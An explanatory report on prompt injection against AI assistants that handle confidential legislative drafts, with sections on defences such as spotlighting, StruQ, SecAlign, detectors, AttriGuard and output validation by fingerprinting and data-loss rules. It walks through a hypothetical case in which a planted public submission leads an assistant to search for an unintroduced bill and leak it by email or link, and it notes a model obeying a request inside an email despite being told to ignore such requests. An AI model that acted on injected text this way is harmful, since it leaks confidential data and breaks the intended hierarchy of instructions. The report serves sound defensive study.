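# Prompt injection defences and output validation for AI assistants that handle confidential legislative data

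## The assistant, the confidential material and the attack

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows the instructions in that text. Often the attacker does this without using the software directly, by putting the text in an email or web page that the model reads while working for somebody else. The more the software can access, the more dangerous the attack. Legislatures have begun to approve AI assistants for staff who handle official data, some of which is confidential, including bills not yet introduced, lawyers' advice to members, the papers of closed committee meetings and constituents' personal problems.

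### How the assistant works

Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, an assistant with tools can also search a file store, open a document or send an email. To do this, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names an action and its details, such as the search terms or the recipient and body of an email. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. The model then writes either another tool call or its reply to the user.

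At each step the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents the software has retrieved, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's own earlier output. Markers known as role tags show where each part begins and what kind of text it is. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers intend these tags to set an order of authority, in which standing instructions outrank the user's messages and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions.

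### What a legislature keeps confidential

Most legislative confidentiality is temporary. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Confidentiality of Legislative Communications*, an article of the state's statutes, specifies when it ends. The article protects a legislator's request for a draft, the legislator's name, the papers submitted with the request and the text that staff write in response. The text becomes public when a member introduces it as a bill, an amendment when a member offers it in committee or on the floor, and a memorandum when somebody distributes it at a committee meeting in open session. Papers that circulate only in private stay confidential, as does a draft that its sponsor abandons. Employees must keep what they learned confidential even after they leave, unless the matter has become public or the legislator consents.

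The same article defines who may not see a draft. Staff may not reveal it to anyone who is not a legislative employee, a term that excludes legislators. A drafter can therefore discuss a bill with a colleague but needs the sponsor's consent before showing it to a second legislator. If the second legislator asks for something substantially similar, the drafter may reuse the wording, provided nobody learns who asked first. *Confidentiality and Protections for Legislative Activities* (Clark, 2025), written for the National Conference of State Legislatures, reproduces a comparable Ohio rule that requires staff to keep a confidential relationship with each member. Staff may therefore be allowed to share a draft with one member's office but not with another's.

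The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft legislation for members and committees of the US House of Representatives, treats all communications with it as confidential and subject to the attorney-client relationship. Introducing a bill does not by itself make the related legal advice and correspondence public.

In Canada the House of Commons claims the right to see a bill before outsiders do. The House's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Geoff Regan 2015* quotes Speaker Milliken's 2006 ruling that a bill on notice, the formal step before introduction, "must remain confidential until introduced in the House", though ministers may consult experts and the public before that point. When the contents of Bill C-14 came out early in 2016, the Speaker found a prima facie question of privilege, meaning that someone appeared on first view to have infringed the House's rights, as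 the House's *Parliamentary Privilege / Rights of the House* reports. In April 2024 the Speaker observed that premature disclosure had usually counted as contempt of the House, according to the debates republished on the website openparliament.ca.

The Congressional Research Service's *Casework in a Congressional Office* (2017) covers the rules for casework, the help a member gives at a constituent's request. A casework file can hold medical, tax or immigration details, and a bill's introduction or a vote never makes it public. Members can ask the House's lawyers about the confidentiality of such information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Office of General Counsel*. The *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* (2022), a template for House offices, lists constituents among the people whose confidences may need heightened security under House policy.

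### Prompt injection and its cause

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had just shown that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, would abandon a translation task when the text to be translated contained a contrary instruction. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, credited Goodside with the examples and named the flaw after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

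In direct prompt injection, the user's own message contains the hostile text. In a legislature, this matters mainly when the user is an insider, such as a staff member who tries to talk the assistant into showing another member's draft. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in material that the assistant reads while working. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on their own test applications. They found that text on a web page could steer the model even when human readers could not see it. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that can read and send email and have access to private data.

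The comparison with databases explains why the flaw has been so hard to fix. Programs send commands to a database in a formal language, SQL. Careless websites used to build a command by inserting a visitor's text directly into it, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. Parameterised queries solved this problem. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills the blank, so it can only treat the visitor's text as a value.

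In 2022, Willison hoped that language models could have separate slots for instructions and data, as databases do. By April 2023, he had added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model processes everything in the same way, by predicting the next token from the tokens so far. Role tags are also tokens in that sequence, so their effect depends on how well training has taught the model to heed them.

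*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models distinguish instructions from the text they are asked to process. Each test item gave a model a task, some text and a probe, which is a small extra question with a telltale answer. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. Each item ran twice, once with the probe among the instructions and once with it in the data. Among the items where the telltale word appeared when the probe was an instruction, the separation score is the share where the word did not appear when the probe was in the data. A score of 1 means the model never acted on a probe in the data, and a score of 0 means it always did. None of the models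 reached a high score on the set of 9,160 items.

One example from the same paper closely resembles legislative office work and involves no attacker. The researchers set up a small model, Phi-3, as an email client, told it to ignore any requests inside emails and asked it for a summary. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

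Those models are two years old, and newer ones do better against ordinary attacks. In one test by Ye and colleagues, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. But the boundary between roles still isn't firm. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which role tag surrounded a piece of neutral text, then applied them to a conversation about gardening. The style of the text affected the results more than its tags did. The classifiers identified the model's reasoning passages as its own reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's.

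They also grouped 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data by how strongly the injected text registered as something other than tool output. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least confusion to 70% in the group with the most. This is a correlation, but it fits David C's argument that training models to put instructions ahead of data tries to impose a distinction that the technology does not inherently make.

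### Three conditions for a leak

An assistant that follows a stranger's instructions does limited harm if it knows nothing secret or has no means of passing the secret on. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text that an outsider could have written or altered;
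- a way to send data out.

Confidential text can leak through an ordinary-looking link or image, because a web address can carry text to the server it points to. The text is sent when the user clicks the link or when the image loads by itself.

In a hypothetical drafting office, an assistant summarises the submissions that the public emails in on pending proposals. It can search the office's store of unintroduced bills, so that staff can ask which drafts a submission relates to. It can also send email, and it displays links in its replies. This assistant meets all three conditions, although none of its features would seem reckless on its own.

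Suppose one submission contains an injection aimed at a tax bill that no member has introduced. A clerk asks for a summary of the morning's submissions. The software puts the hostile submission into the model's input beside the clerk's request, and the model acts on the injected text as though the clerk had typed it. It writes a tool call to search the bill store. The search succeeds because the assistant works with the clerk's permissions, and the software adds the bill's text to the model's input. The leak comes only with the model's next output, which could be an email to an outside address or a reply with a link that contains part of the bill. The clerk may see only an ordinary summary. This kind of leak is called exfiltration, the movement of confidential data to someone not entitled to it.

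David C classes the flaw as a confused deputy problem, an older type of vulnerability in which a program with privileges uses them on behalf of someone who has none. Here, the assistant searched the bill store for the person who sent the submission, who could not have searched it themselves.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this particular leak, but the office will find none of them easy to give up, since reading mail from strangers is a large part of what the assistant is for. Real products have leaked data in this way, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union's guideline *Security management* warns parliaments that AI systems for handling public input at scale may become targets for manipulation.

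Confidential material can also leak within the legislature. If the assistant emails another member's staff a summary that quotes the tax bill, the sponsor loses control of the draft, just as with an outside leak. A rule against mail to outside addresses would not stop that message.

### What the tests measure

Researchers who test a defence usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The figure depends on what they count as success. In their test with a web page, Ye and colleagues counted an attack only if the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. Counting any sign that the model had started to follow the injected instruction would give a higher figure for the same behaviour.

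An attack's chance of success also depends on how often the attacker can try. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite results that the AI company Anthropic reported for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work: attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, 4.7% would compound to about 38% after ten (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% after a hundred, so repetition evidently helps the attacker less than that. But a hundred attempts still turn a small risk into a better than even chance, and anyone can send a drafting office a hundred emails.

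A defence that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without some measure of how much the defence disrupts legitimate work. One such measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a defence wrongly flags or blocks. Suppose the hypothetical office receives 5,000 submissions, five of them hostile, and screens them with a detector, a separate model or rule set that labels text as an injection or as safe. At a false positive rate of 2%, the detector flags about 100 harmless submissions. Even if it catches all five attacks, about 95% of its alarms are false, and each false alarm means that evidence from a member of the public is delayed or goes unread. Another measure is task completion, the share of ordinary jobs that the assistant still finishes correctly with the defence switched on.

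Tests also differ in how the attacks are chosen. A static test uses a fixed list, drawn up without regard to the defence. It takes little effort to run, is repeatable and lets researchers compare defences. Narisetty and colleagues object that readers take the results as a measure of resistance to attackers, when the test measures only resistance to a known set of attacks. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit. For the drafting office, that might be a lobbying firm that buys the same assistant, tries out submissions on its own copy and sends in only the one that works.

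## Defences that filter input or train the model

The lobbying firm's submission reaches the drafting office as an ordinary email. Before the assistant acts on it, the office's software can change how the text is presented to the model, screen it with a detector, or run the model a second time and compare the results. The office can also choose a model whose developer trained it to ignore instructions in such text. These defences are easy to adopt because they leave the assistant's powers unchanged. It can still search the bill store and send email, so the tax bill stays safe only as long as some model interprets the submission correctly.

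### Rules, marks and reminders

The simplest defence is a sentence in the developer's standing instructions that tells the model to ignore any instructions in the documents it reads. But the rule is in the same sequence of tokens as the documents, and the model has to identify which words the rule covers. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) found that such rules had only modest effects by themselves. The paper proposed spotlighting, which alters untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from other text, and explains the alteration in the standing instructions.

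The simplest version, delimiting, puts a marker before and after the text. Hines and colleagues include it only for comparison, since an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so "we oppose the levy" might become "we^oppose^the^levy", and a sentence from the middle of the submission is still marked. The software can pick a new random marker for each request, so learning one doesn't help an attacker with the next. Five characters drawn from a set of 20 give 3.2 million possible markers (20⁵). Encoding converts the whole text to base64, a standard scheme that rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Strong models can read base64 directly. Weaker ones make mistakes, and a misread figure in a tax submission would be a problem even without an attack.

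In the drafting office, the planted instruction would reach the model with marks throughout its text, and the standing instructions would tell the model never to obey marked text. The defence assumes that the model will apply this rule to the marked text. Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that the marks work mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases, so that the model is less likely to recognise them as commands. If so, an instruction that the model can still understand when its tokens are broken up would get through. Google also estimated that its version roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted passages. These are usually a small part of the input, but they make up most of it for an assistant that summarises submissions.

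Developers can also put worked examples in the standing instructions, each showing an injection and the right response to it. Hines and colleagues caution that these examples can only reflect attacks that are already known.

Another technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the clerk's request after the submissions, so that the model reads it last. This helps if the injection works by distracting the model from its task. It helps much less if the submission presents a search for the tax bill as a necessary step in writing the summary, because the repeated request then gives the model no reason to refuse the search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for one successful attack on sandwiching.

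### Training the model to ignore data

Ordinary training teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input, so a rule in the prompt has to counteract that training. Developers can instead train the model to respect the order of authority behind the role tags, so that it follows the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024, and OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. In the drafting office, the clerk's request for a summary would outrank anything in the submission. The planted instruction gets through if the model mistakes the submission's text for something of higher rank, which is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

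*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) splits the model's input into two channels, one for the instruction and one for the data. Ordinary software, called the front end, receives the two separately and joins them with reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries used only to mark boundaries. The front end repeatedly deletes these markers from the data until none remain, so an outsider can't forge a boundary. Lookalikes may survive the filter, but they reach the model as ordinary text.

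The researchers then train a model on this format. Half of the training examples contain an instruction, usually some data, and the right answer. In the other half, wherever there is data, the researchers add a second instruction to it, sometimes made to look like the start of a new task. The target is still the answer to the genuine instruction. Training makes the right answer y more likely given the whole input x by minimising −log p(y|x). The added instructions come from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model can't learn to reject them by their style or topic and has to rely on their position.

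This protects the tax bill only if the model ignores injections unlike those in its training and the software puts the submission in the data channel. The second condition is a problem for chat assistants, because a clerk who pastes a submission into the chat box along with a question puts both in the same channel. Chen and colleagues limit StruQ to programs that call a model, because they doubt that chatbot users will want to mark which parts of a message are instructions and which are data.

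StruQ's training shows the model only the right answer. This would hardly matter for a two-way classifier, since making one label more likely makes the other less likely. But as Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) point out in *SecAlign*, a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vᴸ different outputs of length L. Raising the probability of one answer barely affects most of the others, including the one the attacker wants.

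SecAlign therefore trains on triples, each made of an input with a planted instruction, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In the paper's example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes the job, which is to check whether a number is prime. Somebody has added a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected one is a reply about dinosaurs. A program can build these triples by joining up existing examples, with no human labelling. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

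L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π gives the probabilities from the model being trained, and π₀ gives those from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the ratios affect the loss. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. The frozen copy limits how far the model drifts. Without this limit, training that only raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other tends to produce incoherent text.

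In the drafting office, the model should prefer a summary to a search for the tax bill. Its training did not include that choice, so SecAlign relies on a preference learned from questions about dinosaurs carrying over to tool calls and new kinds of attack. The training takes fairly little compute. Chen and colleagues used four data-centre graphics processors and adjusted less than 0.5% of the model's weights. But it requires access to those weights, so an office that rents a commercial model mostly depends on what the vendor has done.

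A successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), inserts the instruction at a random position in the data and has the original model write both answers, so that training changes as little as possible apart from the model's response to injections. The finished model takes no more compute to run than before. Untrusted text must go in messages with a separate "input" role. *SecPO* (October 2026) follows the same principle and notes that the existing "tool" role can be used instead.

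*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) objects that this is circular, because the software must already know which text may be hostile in order to label it as untrusted. That goes too far, since software can record that an email came from outside without judging whether it is hostile. But the objection is serious where internal and outside text mix. A staff memo may quote a submission at length, or the assistant may have saved its own summary of one. If the software labels such a file as internal, it will trust an instruction planted in the submission as if staff had written it.

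### Detectors

A detector checks a submission before it reaches the assistant. The simplest kind compares the text with a list of patterns, such as stock phrases that attackers use or characters that human readers can't see. Pattern rules run almost instantly, and staff can find out exactly why one flagged a submission, but the rules miss attacks that use new wording.

Small fine-tuned classifiers, such as Meta's PromptGuard and the academic PIGuard, learn from labelled examples of injections and harmless text. The classifier scores each passage, and the software flags or withholds anything above a chosen threshold. Legislative submissions may be hard to classify because they tell legislators what to do, and one that proposes amendments can consist almost entirely of instructions to omit one clause and insert another. A lower threshold catches more injections but also flags more of these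 submissions. PIGuard was designed to reduce such false alarms, which its developers call overdefence.

A second language model can also check the input for injected instructions. PromptArmor prompts an off-the-shelf model to find and remove them, so the rest of the submission still reaches the assistant. A large model can assess the meaning of a passage better than a list of phrases can, but each passage requires another model call, and the second model might itself follow the injected instructions.

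Any of these would probably catch a submission that bluntly orders the assistant to send out the tax bill. A submission claiming that office procedure is to send drafts to an outside auditor is much harder to spot. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example of this kind that got past PromptArmor. Detectors rely on an injection looking different from the honest text around it, and here it doesn't. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) makes the same criticism of both filters and prompting defences, which it says act on the surface form of the text.

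### Checks that compare a model's behaviour

A detector can instead test how a passage affects a model. In a known-answer check, the software gives a separate model a random code and tells it to repeat the code and ignore the submission that follows. If the model repeats the code, the software treats the submission as clean. Otherwise, something in the submission presumably overrode the instruction to repeat the code, and the software withholds the submission.

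DataSentinel, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, improves the check by making the checking model unusually easy to hijack. Its training alternates between searching for injections that don't stop the model from returning its code and adjusting the model so that they do. The check would catch the hostile submission if the planted instruction distracted this model from returning its code. The method assumes that whatever hijacks the assistant also hijacks the checker. But the checker has no clerk, bill store or mail tool, so text written for the assistant's circumstances may have no effect on it.

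MELON runs the assistant a second time, a method that *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls masked re-execution. The second run contains the same submissions, but a neutral request replaces the clerk's. If the assistant proposes to search for the tax bill both times, the clerk's request can't have been the reason, and MELON treats the search as an attack. If the clerk had asked which drafts a submission relates to, only the first run would contain the search, and the call would go ahead. MELON assumes that an injection acts the same way whatever the user asked. If an injection takes effect only alongside a particular kind of request, the two runs differ and MELON lets the call through.

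AttriGuard (He et al.) reverses the comparison by keeping the clerk's request and weakening the untrusted text. This change should remove only the tool calls that the submission prompted.

Suppose the assistant proposes to search for the tax bill. AttriGuard holds the call while a helper model rewrites the submission. The helper turns anything that looks like code or structured data into plain sentences, and turns commands into third-person descriptions. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending one. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons that make an action seem necessary. The assistant then chooses its next step again, using the rewritten submission instead of the original. AttriGuard keeps the clerk's request and the assistant's earlier actions unchanged, because two unconstrained runs of the same model can differ for harmless reasons.

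If the second run contains no such search, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns an empty result with a warning. If it contains the same search with the same details, the call goes ahead. If only the details differ, another model checks whether the call still fits the clerk's request. The assistant keeps working from the original text, so a poor rewrite may block a legitimate action but won't put errors into the summary.

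The test tries to estimate the untrusted text's control effect on a call, which He and colleagues define as log p − log p₀. Here p is the probability that the assistant proposes the call after reading the text as written, and p₀ is the probability if the text supplied facts but did not steer the assistant. If p is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.01, the control effect is about 4.5. If p₀ is instead 0.85, the effect is about 0.06, and the clerk's request explains nearly all of the probability of the call. These probabilities are seldom available for commercial models, so AttriGuard only checks whether the assistant still proposes the call.

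The test covers only tool calls, which leaves the drafting office exposed to leaks through the assistant's replies. When the clerk asks which drafts a submission relates to, the assistant legitimately searches the bill store, and the text of the tax bill enters the model's input. A planted instruction could then make the assistant put part of the bill into a link in its reply. This leak would involve no tool call for AttriGuard to check. He and colleagues place such text-only attacks outside its scope, along with requests that hand the decision to the untrusted text, as when a clerk tells the assistant to do whatever the submissions ask. Even within that scope, an injected action can get past the test if it looks like a natural part of the user's task, as did all the attacks that beat AttriGuard in their tests.

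AgentSentry, from Zhang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison each time a tool returns text. It re-runs the next step from a saved state, without carrying out any actions, and varies the user's request and the returned text separately. It tracks the results over several steps because an injection that the assistant reads early may take effect only later. When an action depends on suspect text, AgentSentry removes the instructions from that text, keeps the facts and lets the assistant continue. This assumes that a model can separate instructions from facts, but in a submission that proposes amendments, the same words may be both.

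### Costs and the case for using them

He and colleagues timed most of these defences while the assistant was under attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The table gives the average time per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash (seconds) | Llama 3.3 70B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Spotlighting | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| Repeating the user's task | 14.1 | 24.2 |
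| PromptGuard | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| PIGuard | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| PromptArmor | 21.1 | 17.7 |
| DataSentinel | 25.8 | 17.4 |
| MELON | 16.6 | 29.5 |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 | 41.2 |

The two classifiers appear to save time because they remove text that the assistant would otherwise process. The time saved is not worthwhile if the clerk needed that text. AttriGuard roughly triples the wait, which a clerk may accept for a morning's summary but perhaps not for every question.

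An office could add most of these defences to an existing assistant within days, whereas enforcement outside the model may mean rebuilding the assistant. Many attackers will only copy known injections from the internet, and these defences stop a good share of those. The defences can also be combined. He et al. suggest running AttriGuard on top of a model with defensive training, which makes sense because the two rest on different assumptions. Adding a second classifier to the first would help less, since text that gets past one may well get past the other.

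The defences also make a persistent attacker work harder. Chen and colleagues, in *StruQ*, found that automated searches for a working injection took more than 100 times as much computing time as the simpler attacks. They suggest limiting how often anyone can try, so the operator can spot and ban people who keep refining an attack. That would stop someone who sends the drafting office a hundred variants of the same email, but not the lobbying firm, which searches on its own copy of the assistant. Such searches can succeed given enough computing power and knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences, most of them in more than 90% of attempts.

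## How output validation works

Output validation means checking what the model produces before software sends it in an email, displays it as a reply or saves it to a file. The tax bill can leave the drafting office only through one of these actions. If one of the lobbying firm's submissions gets past every filter and the model starts to follow it, the office therefore still has a chance to stop a leak.

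*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) shows how much such a check can add to the earlier defences. If injections make the model propose a leak in a share p of cases, and the check misses a share r of those proposals, a leak occurs in r × p of cases. If p is 2% and r is 10%, leaks occur in 0.2% of cases. But r can rise, because the lobbying firm can use its own copy of the assistant to look for leaks that the check misses.

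### What counts as output

A check on the clerk's screen alone would miss most of the ways in which the bill could get out. The assistant's outputs include:

- the text of its replies, with any links in them;
- images that load by themselves;
- the details in tool calls, including the terms of a web search;
- files that it saves, which anyone with access to the folder can open;
- stored memory, the notes that some assistants keep between sessions, through which one member's business can turn up in work for another.

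Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, also count messages between agents as exits through which data can leak. Their method traces the paths from sensitive data to such exits in an application's code before launch. This matters because a check protects only the exits where it is installed.

The software also has to hold each output until the check finishes. Many assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it, so an image near the top could load before the check reaches the bottom.

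### Content and entitlement

Checking the text of an output can show whether it contains confidential material, but not whether a particular recipient may have it. Under North Carolina's rules, an email that quotes a tax bill before introduction may go to the lawyer drafting the bill, but it may go to a second legislator only with the sponsor's consent. After the bill is introduced, the same email may go to anyone.

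Software can block the office's database password for everyone, because no legitimate reply needs to contain it. The password is also useful only in its exact form.

The tax bill is harder on both counts. Suppose it would end the tax relief on farm fuel. The staff who work on it need the assistant to quote its clauses and compare versions, so a rule that blocked every quotation would make the assistant useless to them. The secret is also mainly the decision itself, which a sentence such as "Farmers will pay more for diesel from April" reveals without copying any phrase from the draft.

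Confidential content can also appear in an output without having leaked. A farming group that has heard nothing about the bill might write to the legislature asking it to keep the relief, and an accurate summary of that letter would mention ending the relief. Feng and Stiller (2026) note in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* that a judge that reads only the output can identify protected content but not where it came from. It may therefore count the summary as a leak of the bill.

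To decide whether a recipient is entitled to see an output, the software needs data on who the recipient is, which documents the content came from and who may read those documents. Models tend to lose the information about who may read a document when they summarise it. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports this loss across 36 scenarios with no attacker, in which one model summarised notes for another. The notes contained facts and limits on their use, such as a remark that something was for the scheduler only. On a scale where 1 means that every limit survived word for word, free-form summaries scored about 0.80 and summaries capped at 25 words about 0.57, while nearly all the facts survived.

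When Wang and colleagues gave the receiving model an explicit list of who could see what, neither of their two main models leaked anything in 48 trials. With a deliberately wrong list, information leaked in 44 of 48 trials. The correct list came from the researchers' own answer key. A drafting office would have to compile its own list and revise it whenever a sponsor agreed to share a draft.

### Format checks and exact matching

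Output validation starts with format checks, which need the least computation. A format check compares a tool call with a schema, a fixed description of the fields the call may contain and the type of value each accepts. Shukla and colleagues tighten these schemas as part of their method, giving priority to fields that accept free text, file paths, web addresses or commands. If the assistant files each summary under one of 50 committees, a field that accepts only those committees' codes can carry at most 5.6 bits of information (log₂ 50), whereas a 2,000-character notes field could hold several clauses of the bill. Format checks can limit leaks without recognising confidential text, but they can't do much about the body of an email, which has to accept ordinary prose.

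Exact matching searches the output for known secrets. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three made-up credentials into a model's standing instructions and blocked any reply that contained a string from those instructions. An attacker may talk the model into revealing a credential, but the filter still blocks the reply if the credential appears verbatim. The filter needs only a finite list of secrets, whereas an input filter has to anticipate every way of asking for them. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing. They concede that reworded or encoded secrets escape this kind of filter.

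The office doesn't have to give its software vendor a readable list of sensitive values. With Microsoft's exact data match service, an organisation uploads only salted hashes of them. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same code, but it is hard to recover the text from the code. The salt is an extra value added to the text before hashing, which makes it harder to test guesses against the codes. Exact data match suits casework, where the secrets include constituents' names and case numbers.

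Some identifiers have a recognisable format, so software can find them without a list. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks between agents, includes patterns for US social security numbers, payment card numbers with valid check digits and medical diagnosis codes. These patterns match text regardless of context, so a constituent's own social security number would trigger an alert even in a letter to that constituent. *SafeGPT* (2026) runs pattern matching on prompts first because it takes less than a millisecond, and compares meaning later. The same reasoning applies to outputs.

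An extra space or capital letter can make an exact comparison fail, so the software normalises the text, or puts it into a standard form, before matching. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) places this step first in a series of checks on outgoing text, so that all the later checks inspect the same normalised version. Normalising undoes changes to the text's appearance but not to its wording.

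### Fingerprints of confidential documents

A leak may contain only part of a bill, so a search for the full text can miss it. Document fingerprinting finds partial copies. The software cuts the bill into short overlapping sequences of words or characters and stores a hash of each. It then cuts up every output the same way and counts the matching hashes.

A clause of 40 words has 33 overlapping sequences of 8 words (40 − 8 + 1). An output that copies half the clause, 20 consecutive words, contains 13 of those sequences (20 − 8 + 1), or 39%. If the software counted matches this way, an office that required a 50% match, the lowest level in an example from Microsoft, would miss the copy. Changing one word near the middle of the copied passage would remove eight of the 13 matches, and a paraphrase may match none.

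The percentage also depends on what the office fingerprints. If it fingerprints a whole bill of 20,000 words, the same 20 copied words would match less than 0.1% of the sequences. The office would do better to fingerprint each clause separately, or to trigger an alert after a fixed number of matches.

*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way to store far fewer hashes while still catching every copied run of at least a chosen length. The software moves a window along the series of hashes and keeps only the smallest hash in each position of the window. Two texts that share a long enough run also share a complete window, and therefore its smallest hash. To catch every run of t units with sequences of k units, the window must cover w = t − k + 1 hashes, and on random data the software keeps about 2/(w + 1) of all hashes. Lengths in the paper are in characters, but the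 arithmetic is the same for words. With t = 20 and k = 8, the window covers 13 hashes and the software stores about one hash in seven.

Legislation produces many innocent matches because bills share standard wording, such as commencement clauses, and a bill that amends an existing act may quote long passages of public law. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) describes a method that discards sequences that also occur in non-confidential documents. The drafting office could use the statute book and all introduced bills as the non-confidential documents.

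Shapira and colleagues also make the sequences less sensitive to rewording. Their software can skip words within a sequence, and it sorts the remaining words alphabetically, so "relief on farm fuel" and "farm fuel relief" both produce "farm, fuel, relief". This takes more storage, because a 40-word clause has 38 plain three-word sequences but 220 if each can skip up to two words. The method still depends on the output reusing some of the bill's words, which the sentence about farmers and diesel does not.

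When a member introduces the bill, the office has to delete the bill's fingerprints, or the software will keep raising alarms whenever staff quote what is now a public document. Shapira and colleagues anticipate this need with the example of a product that stops being secret the day it launches.

Microsoft sells fingerprinting as part of Purview, its data-protection suite, but designed it mainly for standard forms. An administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent application, and the software recognises completed copies. It keeps a hash of the blank form and discards the original. Administrators can require an exact match or set a threshold between 30% and 90%. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. The software can't check password-protected files or files that contain only images. A template needs at least 256 characters, so a 40-word clause could be too short,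 and each organisation can have only about 100 fingerprints, which may not cover a busy office's drafts.

### Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that staff or software attach to a file. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule triggers an action, such as blocking an email or warning its sender, when it detects a specified label, fingerprint or pattern.

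A DLP rule can also take account of the people involved, so it can partly check entitlement. In Microsoft's patent example, the rule stops most employees from sending out patent documents but exempts the legal department. Legislative rules are more fine-grained. Whether an email may go to a second legislator can depend on what one sponsor agreed to that morning, which a list of departments doesn't record.

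In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, label rules take effect before the model writes anything. Microsoft says that when an administrator excludes a label, Copilot doesn't use the contents of files with that label in its answers. This is stronger than checking the answer, because the model can't reword a text it never received. But it also means that the lawyers drafting the tax bill can't use Copilot on it. The file may still appear among the answer's citations, and a name like "Farm Fuel Relief (Repeal) Bill" would reveal the policy.

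A label works only if someone has applied it and the product enforces it. Copilot's label rules cover emails sent since the start of 2025, so they don't cover legal advice that a member received by email in 2024. The rules used to cover files only in two of Microsoft's storage services. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, starting in mid-April. Separate rules check what the user types for sensitive information, but they don't scan files uploaded with a question.

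The label must also stay with the content. If a clerk pastes a clause into an unlabelled memo, or the assistant writes a new summary of the bill, a rule that depends on labels doesn't apply to the new file until someone labels it. Information-flow control is an attempt to solve this problem by carrying labels along as data moves. Labels have also failed in deployed products.

### Canaries

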